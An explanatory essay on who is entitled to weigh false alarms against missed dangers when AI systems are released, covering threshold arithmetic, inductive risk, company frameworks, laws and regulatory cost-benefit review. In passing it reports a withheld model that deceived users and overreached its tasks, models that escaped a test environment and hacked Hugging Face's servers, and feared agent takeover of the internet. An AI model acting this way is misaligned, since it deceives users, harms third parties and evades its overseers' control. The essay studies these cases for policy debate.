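# Who is entitled to set the relative costs of AI false alarms and missed dangers

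## Two ways of being wrong about AI danger, and why weighing them is a value judgement

Before a new AI system is released to the public, someone has to judge whether it is too dangerous to release, and the evidence is always incomplete. They may hold back a system that is safe enough, which is a false alarm, or release one that is dangerous, which is a missed danger. A more cautious policy produces more false alarms and fewer missed dangers. Anyone who sets such a policy therefore has to decide, openly or not, how bad each error is. The costs assigned to the two errors are called loss weights.

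People disagree about who is entitled to set the relative weights of false alarms and missed dangers. At present the companies that build AI systems mostly do, and some people think they should. On the technocratic account, qualified experts or regulators may set the weights. On the democratic account, the weights must come from the public or its representatives. On the risk-bearer consent account, the people exposed to a danger must agree either to the danger itself or to the terms on which others impose it. The dispute is older than AI, and philosophers worked out much of the reasoning in debates about pesticides and nuclear reactors.

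### A cancelled release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to bring out in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what its users asked for without checking back. Jain also described the decision as a balance: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade off" (quoted in Sunil, 2026, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*). A model has to stay within its task, but a model that gives up whenever it meets an obstacle is not much use either.

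If GPT-6.1 Astra would have done little harm, OpenAI's decision to halt its rollout was a false alarm, and users went without a model better in some respects than its predecessor. If OpenAI had released the model and it had misused people's files and accounts, that would have been a missed danger. Outsiders cannot tell which error the company was closer to. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist who supported the decision, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026) that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

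People may never find out that an alarm was false, because it leaves only a product that nobody used, whereas a missed danger tends to leave victims. GPT-2, an early text generator, is a rare exception. OpenAI delayed its full release in 2019 but did release it later, and it turned out to be harmless. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, nevertheless calls the worry highly reasonable for its time. That seems right, and it means that a false alarm need not be anyone's fault, since even a careful judge with imperfect evidence will eventually make both errors.

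Developers can also hold back to different degrees. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of an earlier Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *path to astra* records that the company later judged that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough, and went ahead. Anthropic, a rival developer, kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release but gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. If the system turns out to be safe, a few weeks' delay does much less harm than a cancellation. So nobody can estimate the harm from a false alarm without first saying what "holding back" would involve. The economist Kaivanto (2025) makes this point about regulation generally in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*.

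### The release threshold

The link between the loss weights and the decision is simple arithmetic. Let p be the probability that a system is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed danger, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Holding the system back is a mistake only if the system is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Releasing it is a mistake only if the system is dangerous, so its expected cost is pM. Holding back is the cheaper course when

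pM > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F/(F + M).

The fraction on the right is the release threshold, p\*. The decision-maker holds the system back if the probability that it is dangerous is above p\*. Dividing top and bottom by F gives p\* = 1/(1 + M/F), so the threshold depends only on the cost ratio M/F, which is how many times worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

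Courts work with thresholds of this kind. In *Uncertainty and the Producer Strategy*, a chapter of *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1991) notes that a civil court asks only whether the claim is more probable than not, which amounts to treating the two possible mistakes as equally bad. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Kaivanto puts that standard at a probability of guilt above 99%. By the same arithmetic, a court that applies it treats convicting an innocent person as at least 99 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a ratio that forensic evidence could not have established.

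Suppose, using invented figures, that society as a whole would lose 10 units from a false alarm about an AI system (through slower medical research and lost income, for example) and 990 from a missed danger. The developer, counting only its own losses, would lose 2 units from a false alarm and 18 from a missed danger. The test results are the same in both cases, and so is the estimated probability of danger, 4%.

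| | Cost of false alarm | Cost of missed danger | Cost ratio | Release threshold | Expected cost of holding back at 4% | Expected cost of releasing at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 10 | 990 | 99 | 1% | 9.6 | 39.6 |
| Developer alone | 2 | 18 | 9 | 10% | 1.92 | 0.72 |

The developer is better off releasing the system and society is better off if it is held back, even though both have the same facts. Releasing it saves the developer 1.2 units and causes society an expected loss of 30. More testing would end the disagreement only if it pushed the probability that the system is dangerous below 1% or above 10%.

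The threshold of the developer in the table differs from society's because the developer bears a fifth of the loss from a false alarm but only a fifty-fifth of the loss from a missed danger. A smaller stake alone would not change the threshold. A developer that bore a fifth of each loss, 2 units and 198, would have a threshold of 1%, the same as society's.

The same disagreement appears when the question is how much evidence is enough. Kaivanto treats AI regulation with signal detection theory, the part of statistics concerned with where to place the cut-off between a real signal and noise. A regulator using this method starts from a test result and asks how many times more probable that result would be if the system were dangerous than if it were safe. When correct decisions cost nothing, the regulator should intervene once this ratio passes

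(prior probability of safety ÷ prior probability of danger) × (F ÷ M),

which is the threshold rule in another form. Suppose one system in a thousand is dangerous. With society's weights, a test result about 10 times as probable from a dangerous system is enough to stop the release. With the developer's weights the result has to be 111 times as probable. A laboratory could hand both of them the same report and one would find it alarming, the other thin.

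The rule assumes that the two losses can be traded against each other, and some people reject that. The mild form of the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective protection against serious harm, is compatible with a threshold. The most extreme version that Kaivanto discusses forbids an activity until science has shown that the damage will not occur, which in practice sets the threshold at zero. Some advocates of an opposing "innovation principle" are nearly as absolute in the other direction. People who reject the trade-off are also taking a position on how to weigh the losses, but no ratio of the two losses can express it.

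### What to call the errors

Statisticians call the two errors type I and type II, but which is which depends on the default assumption. A type I error is rejecting a null hypothesis (the default assumption under test) that is true, and a type II error is failing to reject one that is false. Shrader-Frechette and Kaivanto both take harmlessness as the default, so for them a type I error is a false alarm. A regulator who required developers to prove safety would assume by default that the system is dangerous, so for that regulator a type I error would be a missed danger.

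"False positive" is even more misleading. Shrader-Frechette first uses it for asserting an effect where none exists, which would be a false alarm, and three pages later for judging an unsafe technology acceptable, which is a missed danger. In the same chapter, Shrader-Frechette argues for protecting the public first and also calls the two errors "industry risk" and "public risk". Those labels keep the same meanings throughout, but they build in an assumption about who loses from each error, and users and patients can also lose from a false alarm.

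### The argument from inductive risk

The threshold rule suggests a neat division of labour in which scientists supply p and somebody else supplies F and M. A line of philosophers has denied that the division can be so clean. Richard Rudner made the case in 1953, Carl Hempel later gave it the name "argument from inductive risk", and Heather Douglas developed it in a paper of 2000 and a book of 2009. Inductive risk is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence, where the error has consequences beyond science. As Fjørtoft (2023) sets it out in *Inductive Risk and the Legitimacy of Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

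1. No amount of evidence guarantees that a hypothesis is true.
2. A scientist who accepts or rejects a hypothesis therefore risks being wrong, and has to decide how much evidence is enough.
3. With the evidence fixed, a stricter standard makes one kind of error rarer only by making the other more common.
4. Some of these errors have social or political consequences.
5. Data cannot settle which consequences are worse, so in these cases the choice of standard calls for a value judgement.

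Ordinary statistics illustrates step 3. Researchers may call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as striking less than 5% of the time, or they may insist on 1%. The stricter rule lets through fewer spurious effects but misses more real ones. Many fields have settled on 5%, though no experiment showed it to be correct. Larger studies can reduce both kinds of error, and better tests of AI systems could do the same, but someone still has to choose a cut-off when the testing stops. Rudner's example was that we would demand more certainty that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

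The argument does not justify wishful thinking. Douglas separates two roles for values, a distinction the philosopher Magnus (2021) restates in *The scope of inductive risk*. Values play an indirect role when they help set how much evidence is enough, which the argument requires. They play a direct role when someone believes a claim because it would be nice if it were true, which Douglas rules out. An engineer with a launch date approaching may have strong reasons to want a model to be safe, but those reasons have no bearing on whether it is. In Magnus's formulation, four conditional values are relevant: how good or bad it would be to believe a claim, and not to believe it, if it is true and if it is false. The threshold rule is the special case in which both ways of being right are given a value of zero.

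Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, so that people with decisions to make can apply their own weights. He added that no single standard of acceptance could serve everyone. A doctor about to vaccinate a child and a vet about to vaccinate a monkey may both want to know whether a batch of vaccine is free of live virus, but they have different amounts to lose.

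This is a good reply, since publishing the 4% figure in the example would let society and the developer each draw their own conclusion. Rudner had already anticipated the move and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 4% has accepted the hypothesis that 4% is the right figure. Jeffrey answered that one can have a degree of belief without accepting any further claim about it. That may well be true of a private state of mind, but it helps less with a public report when defensible estimates run from, say, 0.5% to 4% and so fall on both sides of society's threshold. Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single number, but someone still has to decide how wide to make it.

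Douglas's rejoinder concerns the earlier stages of research, before there is a probability to report. In one of her cases, pathologists examined the same slides of liver from rats exposed to dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. A researcher who counts the borderline slides as tumours will make the chemical look more dangerous. Someone testing an AI system faces much the same choice when a model leaves a failed step out of its report, which could be deception or just a sloppy summary. The final probability depends on dozens of such judgements. This seems the stronger of the two rejoinders, because a scientist cannot answer it by reporting the final result more carefully.

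Someone has to make the value judgement on either view. Jeffrey leaves it to whoever acts on the scientist's probability, while Rudner and Douglas hold that the scientist makes part of it too. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the public got a verdict that the model fell short of the threshold, not the probability that Jeffrey would have scientists report. That verdict already combined the evidence with the weights given to the two kinds of error.

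A value judgement in an assessment does not have to be the assessor's own. Magnus gives the example of a hospital technician who follows a standard blood-testing procedure without knowing what trade-offs went into it. Those trade-offs reflect the values of an institution, or of people who designed the procedure years ago for reasons now forgotten. An employee who checks a model against a fixed pass mark may be in the same position.

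### Likelihood, badness and authority

Arguments about AI releases often mix three separate questions: how likely the danger is, how bad each error would be, and who is entitled to decide how bad. In the comments on OpenAI's decision, Baronchelli's remark about missing information concerned likelihood, and Jain's trade-off between overreach and laziness concerned how bad the errors are. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, addressed authority when he told the Science Media Centre that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Barez also welcomed the decision, which is consistent, because one can think a company chose correctly and still deny that it was entitled to make the choice.

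How bad each error would be is partly a factual question. Forecasters can estimate how many people a cyberattack would hurt, or how many months a delay would set back medical research. But deciding how much the injuries should count against the months is a value judgement, which raises the question of who has the authority to make it.

Who is entitled to set the loss weights depends on how each person is involved in the risk. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson distinguishes three roles that appear in almost every decision about risk: the risk-exposed, who may suffer the harm; the beneficiary, who gains from the risk being taken; and the decision-maker, who decides whether to take it. One person may hold several roles. A mountaineer climbing alone holds all three, so nobody else is entitled to set the loss weights. With an AI release, the roles are divided among different people. OpenAI decides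 and expects to profit, and it is exposed to some of the harm through lawsuits and damage to its reputation. A paying user gains from the product and runs some of the risk. Someone who has never used the product, but whose data an overreaching agent could access, is exposed to the risk and has little part in the other two roles.

That last position has a real example. According to Sunil, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that some of its models had escaped a controlled test environment and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face suffered the intrusion because of tests that OpenAI had chosen to run.

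## Developers set the weights now, and the case for leaving it to them

As of December 2026, the company that builds a frontier AI system (one of the most capable of its time) usually decides whether to release it. Documents called safety frameworks describe how companies make that decision. They seldom state how heavily a company weighs missed dangers against false alarms, but the rules in them imply a ratio.

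### From a capability threshold to a release decision

Most frameworks use if-then rules. The company picks a danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, and a measurable sign of it, such as a score on a test of laboratory skills. If a new model's score passes a set mark, called the capability threshold, the company must have safeguards of a set strength in place before it goes ahead. If it can't make the safeguards strong enough, it should pause development or deployment until it can, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

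In principle, a company decides the largest risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm, and derives both the capability threshold and the required strength of the safeguards from this risk tolerance. In practice, it may never write a risk tolerance down. Its choice of safeguards then determines how much risk it accepts, and outsiders will find that level of risk hard to scrutinise.

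A company's cost ratio can be worked out from the weakest safeguards it would accept, if the risk without them is known. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model released without safeguards would have a 20% chance of leading to a catastrophe. If the company requires safeguards that cut that risk by at least 95%, its release threshold is a 1% risk and its cost ratio is 99, the same as society's in the earlier example. If it requires only a 50% cut, its threshold is 10% and its ratio is 9, the same as the developer's in that example. Requiring a 99% cut would imply a ratio of 499. The engineers who set the required strength of a safeguard may not notice that they are also choosing a cost ratio, because the requirement looks like a technical specification.

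Nobody outside the company can do this calculation without the 20% figure or a similar estimate. OpenAI implicitly set the cost ratio for its earlier Astra model when it decided how much risk reduction was enough to go ahead.

### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries, and gave companies credit for consulting the public or regulators about how much risk is tolerable. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

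All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many of their thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Companies also tend to write that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and they often leave it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero.

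These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The comparison with nuclear power and aviation is also demanding, since those industries had decades of accidents to learn from. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they calculate that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted all the best practices already in use among the twelve. On risk analysis and evaluation, which includes risk tolerance, that company would score only 39%. So even a company willing to copy its most careful rivals would find little guidance on how much risk to accept.

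### What Altman and Amodei say about the trade-off

Because the frameworks are so vague, chief executives' public remarks are some of the best evidence of how developers weigh the two errors. In October 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and "people having the agency". TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things" happening* (2026) reports that he would refuse a trade in which OpenAI prevented all major hacks, scams and misuse, because he expects people to do orders of magnitude more good with AI than harm. He made an exception for "the really catastrophic risks", including "a serious loss of control to AI".

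Altman is in effect using two cost ratios, a low one for hacks and scams and a very high one for catastrophes. That is sensible, but he gave no figure for either. The second ratio cannot be infinite, because no test can reduce the probability of losing control of an AI system to zero, and a company that accepted no chance of it would never release anything. It is also not always clear which ratio applies. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, was both a hack and a small-scale loss of control.

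Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed both errors at more length the month before in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that holding back would deprive people of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Against these benefits he weighs the danger shown by the Hugging Face intrusion. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar group of AI agents, equally misaligned but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

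Amodei proposes slowing AI development without stopping it. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to doing at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He thinks even an extra year or two spent making models safer could greatly reduce the danger. If the alarm proved false, a delay would do much less harm than a cancellation because the cures would still arrive, but it could still harm some people, as his father's death shows.

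In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero, and that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies that getting the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably with an international agreement, and favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. They clearly disagree about how long the safety work will take. They may also disagree about how much risk is worth running, but it's hard to tell without a number for "very small".

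### Who chose the numbers in the laws

Legislators have set some thresholds. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act the same year with thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion, and Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's law. No study could have shown whether 50 or 100 was correct. Treating 50 casualties as equivalent to $1 billion of damage amounts to valuing each casualty at about $20 million, whether the person dies or is seriously injured.

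The figures define how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but not how probable it must be before a company has to hold a model back. A company with a release threshold of 1% and another with a threshold of 10% could both comply with SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish frameworks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate those frameworks. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fines may even give companies a reason to stay vague, because a vague promise is harder to break.

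The European Union also leaves the choice of threshold with companies. A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, and signatories must submit their frameworks to the EU AI Office. Under the Code, each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and justifies them, and the regulator can question its reasons. The company goes ahead with a model only if the model meets those criteria.

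In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and that the bill's language mirrors California's.

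So Anthropic took its numbers from an elected legislature, but California uses them to define the dangers a company must plan for, while the draft bill uses them to limit what the government may block. Read literally, the bill would not let the government block a model that was certain to kill 40 people, unless it also threatened to injure enough others or do enough damage. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had reported Amodei's call for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and arguably makes it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise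 its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

The White House has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". A company with excellent auditors and an attentive board could still choose almost any release threshold, because an audit checks whether the company keeps to its standard, not whether the standard is strict enough.

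Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would have no government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The White House then told them to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting. A body founded by three developers would then set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment.

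### The case for developer discretion

Few developers claim outright that the weights are theirs to set. Amodei wants legislation, and Altman favours lighter regulation but has called for national and international standards. There is still a reasonable case for leaving the decision to developers.

Developers know the most about their own systems. With GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders lacked the information to judge how likely harm was. This is a good reason to let developers estimate the probability of danger, but a weaker reason to let them choose the loss weights. A developer can know exactly how often a model deceives its users without having any special insight into how many months of delay to medical research would be justified to prevent it.

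A defender of developers' discretion can answer, following Douglas, that setting the cost ratio is hard to separate from applying it. Even if a legislature fixed the ratio at 99, the developer's staff would have to apply it, so some of the weighing would stay with them. That is true, but outsiders with enough access can do some of the weighing too. Amodei compares the evaluators he wants inside AI companies to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks.

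Another argument is that a developer can change its framework as soon as its staff discover a new danger, while a law can take years to pass and longer to amend. But companies can weaken a framework just as quickly. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker over time without clear justification. When a company publishes no record of its changes, it is hard to tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards. Speed also matters much more for tests and safeguards, which go out of date with each new model, than for judging how bad 50 deaths are compared with a year's delay to a medicine, which stays the same from one model to the next. A legislature could therefore set the cost ratio and let developers keep the tests up to date.

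Altman's remark about "people having the agency" suggests an argument from freedom. People differ in how much risk they will accept for a useful tool, and a single threshold imposed on everyone overrides those differences. If several companies set their own thresholds, a cautious customer can choose a cautious company. In the same interview, Altman rejected the idea that one laboratory should hold the technology and share out the gains, calling it "a completely unacceptable trade-off" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). The argument is persuasive when the user is the one harmed, for example after giving an agent free access to their own files. It does much less to justify risks to others, such as Hugging Face, which was not a customer that had chosen a bold product over a careful one.

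Finally, developers answer to courts and markets. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to count that harm when it sets its threshold. But liability would have to be designed carefully. If courts made the developer in the earlier example pay society's full 990 units for a missed danger, while its own loss from a false alarm stayed at 2, its threshold would fall from 10% to 0.2%. That is well below society's 1%, so the developer would hold back systems that society would be better off having. Making developers pay only for harm caused by carelessness avoids some of this problem, because a developer that has taken reasonable care can release a useful system without risking the company's survival.

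Amodei favours that kind of liability, but says it is not enough on its own to ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes the passage and agrees, arguing that the incentives do not line up. One reason is that a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. If it caused hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, it might go bankrupt, and in the worst cases there might be nobody left to sue it.

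Amodei puts more faith in a "Race to the Top", in which companies compete to be seen as responsible. When people choose Anthropic over other companies because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since AI companies compete fiercely for staff. But at the end of 2025, each of the twelve companies with frameworks still lacked many practices that at least one of the others had already adopted, which suggests that good practices do not spread readily.

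### Conflict of interest and competition

The obvious objection to leaving the decision to developers is that they make money from releasing models. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the industry, paraphrased Altman's remark as "suck it up, so you can make us rich and powerful". Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make that trade for everyone else, and that polls suggest most Americans want more caution.

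A company can have an interest in a decision and still be right about it. The decisions to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview are evidence that developers sometimes put safety ahead of sales. They do not show that the companies weigh the errors as everyone else would, because a developer with a release threshold of 10% will still cancel a model that it thinks is 30% likely to be dangerous. Its decisions would differ from those under society's 1% threshold only for models with a probability of danger between 1% and 10%, and outsiders hear little about those because companies rarely publish the probabilities.

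Competition can make even a conscientious company less careful. Suppose the developer in the earlier example learns that a rival is about to release a similar model, so holding back would also lose customers. A false alarm now costs the developer 6 units instead of 2. A missed danger still costs it 18, so its release threshold rises from 10% to 25%, although the model is no safer than before. Holding back may also prevent less harm if the rival's model is just as dangerous.

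Some companies have written this reasoning into their policies. Stelling and colleagues found that several measure the risk of their models relative to what competitors have already released. The researchers warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. Each company can truthfully say its release adds little danger, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

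Developers can reply that coordination is the remedy for competitive pressure. Amodei argues that if companies slowed down together, they would have time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage, and SAFA could be a place to agree on how. This is a good reply, but it weakens the argument from markets, because customers can't choose a more cautious company if the companies have all agreed on the same threshold. People in the industry also worry that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and leave some competitors, especially developers of open-source models, with little say over its standards.

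The companies modelled SAFA on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Austin objects that FINRA works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. SAFA would have no such overseer, and its founders have not said what powers it would have over a member that broke the rules.

But a government overseer would not necessarily be more cautious. Austin, who wants more public control, reports that Trump had threatened AI companies with the government's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down AI development. In the autumn of 2026, letting the White House set the weights instead of developers could well have raised the release threshold.

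## The case for experts and regulators

Defenders of the technocratic account want the loss weights to be set by an agency with a permanent staff, published rules and a duty to explain its decisions, not by a president or a company. Agencies of this kind already decide how safe aircraft and medicines have to be. The engineer Chauncey Starr and the legal scholars Stephen Breyer and Cass Sunstein, among others, have argued for giving experts a large part in such decisions.

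### What an agency could do better

One reason to prefer an agency is that the public, and the politicians who answer to it, treat similar risks very differently. The economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi made this complaint a few years before Linnerooth-Buyer described it in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk* (1993). They argued that officials overreact to improbable but vivid dangers such as nuclear accidents and do too little about cars, diet and smoking. Heart disease, smoking and obesity cut American life expectancy at least a hundred times as much as hurricanes, airline crashes or nuclear accidents. If a government follows the public's fears and spends money on preventing a rare disaster when the same money would save more lives elsewhere, people die as a result. An agency that valued every life equally, whatever the danger, would avoid this.

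A government that follows public alarm about AI might block harmless systems after a frightening incident and approve dangerous ones after a quiet year. An agency with a fixed rule would keep the cost ratio the same in both cases. Developers would benefit too, because they can only design a system to meet a threshold if they expect the threshold to stay the same until the system is ready.

An agency also has to give reasons. *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* warns that American courts may overturn a regulator's analysis if the regulator lacks a strong economic argument for its discount rate, the rate at which it marks down future costs and benefits. Citing official guidance is not enough. No judge asks an AI company to justify its cost ratio like this. The duty to give reasons is probably the best argument for the technocratic account, because it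 depends only on officials having to explain their reasoning, not on their having better values than other people.

### How cost-benefit review produces a cost ratio

Since 1993, American agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations, according to Robinson in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. Their three-step method can turn facts about a danger into a cost ratio.

The analyst first needs to express the costs of both errors in the same unit, usually dollars. Deaths are the hardest to convert. Economists start from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life, "statistical" because nobody knows in advance who would have died. It does not measure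 what a particular person's life is worth, and as Linnerooth-Buyer points out, most people would refuse any sum in exchange for certain death.

In the second step, analysts count a future loss as smaller than the same loss today, because money can earn interest and most people would rather have a benefit sooner. At a discount rate of 3% a year, $1 billion of harm in thirty years counts as $412 million now, and at 7% as $131 million.

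The third step, break-even analysis, deals with whatever the analyst cannot estimate. The analyst works out how large an unknown benefit would have to be for a rule to pay for itself. The NRC, which regulates American nuclear power, gives the example of a rule that costs $105 million a year and reduces water pollution. Even if the agency has no price for a cleaner river, it can ask whether cleaner rivers could reasonably be worth that much. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022), which explains the method, accepts that the final decision rests with the president and his appointees.

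When the unknown is the probability of a danger, the break-even point is a release threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, after which nobody can recall it. A regulator could make the developer first retrain the model on data that leaves out detailed information about dangerous viruses. That would cost $30 million, including the delay. If the model is dangerous, someone will use it ten years later in an attack that kills 500 people and does $1 billion of damage. Retraining would have a 50% chance of preventing the attack.

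At $10 million per life, the 500 deaths count as $5 billion, so the whole attack costs $6 billion. Retraining a dangerous model would therefore save $3 billion on average, which is worth $2.23 billion today at a discount rate of 3%. The safeguard pays for itself if

p × $2.23 billion > $30 million, which is the same as p > 1.3%.

By the same figures, a false alarm wastes the $30 million. A missed danger saves that money but loses the $2.23 billion, for a net loss of $2.20 billion, about 73 times the cost of a false alarm.

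| Discount rate | Average saving if the model is dangerous | Cost ratio | Release threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 billion | 99 | 1.0% |
| 2% | $2.46 billion | 81 | 1.2% |
| 3% | $2.23 billion | 73 | 1.3% |
| 7% | $1.53 billion | 50 | 2.0% |

A regulator who thought the model had a 1.5% chance of being dangerous would require retraining if the discount rate were 3%, but not if it were 7%. The discount rate matters this much only because the attack is ten years away. If the attack were one year away, all four thresholds would be between 1.0% and 1.1%.

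### Circular A-4 and the promise of a steady rule

American agencies take their discount rates from Circular A-4, guidance issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The 2003 version used 7% and 3%. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with 2% (EDGI, *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*). In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the new version and bring back the old one (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). The economist Cordes confirms in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026) that agencies have returned to the 2003 version.

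This history counts against expecting expert review to provide a steady rule. In the retraining example, the cost ratio would have been 73 or 50 under the 2003 guidance, 81 under its 2023 replacement, and then 73 or 50 again, although nobody had learned anything new about the model. Viscusi thinks any Republican administration would probably have revoked the 2023 version, because it helped regulations pass a cost-benefit test.

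The experts had not agreed on the discount rate either. EDGI, an environmental group, reports wide support for 2% among economists and philosophers. Cordes and Viscusi reviewed the 2023 draft for the government, which proposed 1.7%. Cordes suggested that 3% might be easier to defend as the main rate, with 2% as the lower alternative and 4% or 5% as the upper one. Viscusi preferred 2% to 1.7% but wanted agencies to report results at 3% as well. Their reasoning was partly factual, since both suspected that central bank policy had held interest rates unusually low. But a low discount rate also gives more weight to people who will live later, and nobody can work out from interest rates how much weight they deserve.

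### Aircraft and medicines

In American aviation the regulator sets the safety target and manufacturers have to meet it, though their engineers can argue about whether a design does. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a target that the Federal Aviation Administration published in 1988, under which failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. If one type of aircraft flew 5 million hours a year and only just met that target, it would suffer such a failure once every 200 years on average.

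Regulators have set numbers like this in several ways. Koessler and colleagues found that some looked at the risks people already accept in everyday activities such as driving. Most seem to have copied thresholds from other industries or countries, and few carried out a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Maritime regulators did, using a figure from aviation for how much benefit society should get for each death it risks. They measured the benefit by company revenue, which would work badly for AI because a developer may earn little from a scientific advance that helps millions of people.

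Regulators have reached some agreement through copying. Many accept a one-in-a-million annual risk of death for an individual. But the annual probability they accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. Some of this variation may be reasonable, since a society can accept more risk from an activity that brings large benefits or is expensive to make safer. Still, a hundred-thousandfold range is hard to reconcile with the claim that experts treat risks consistently.

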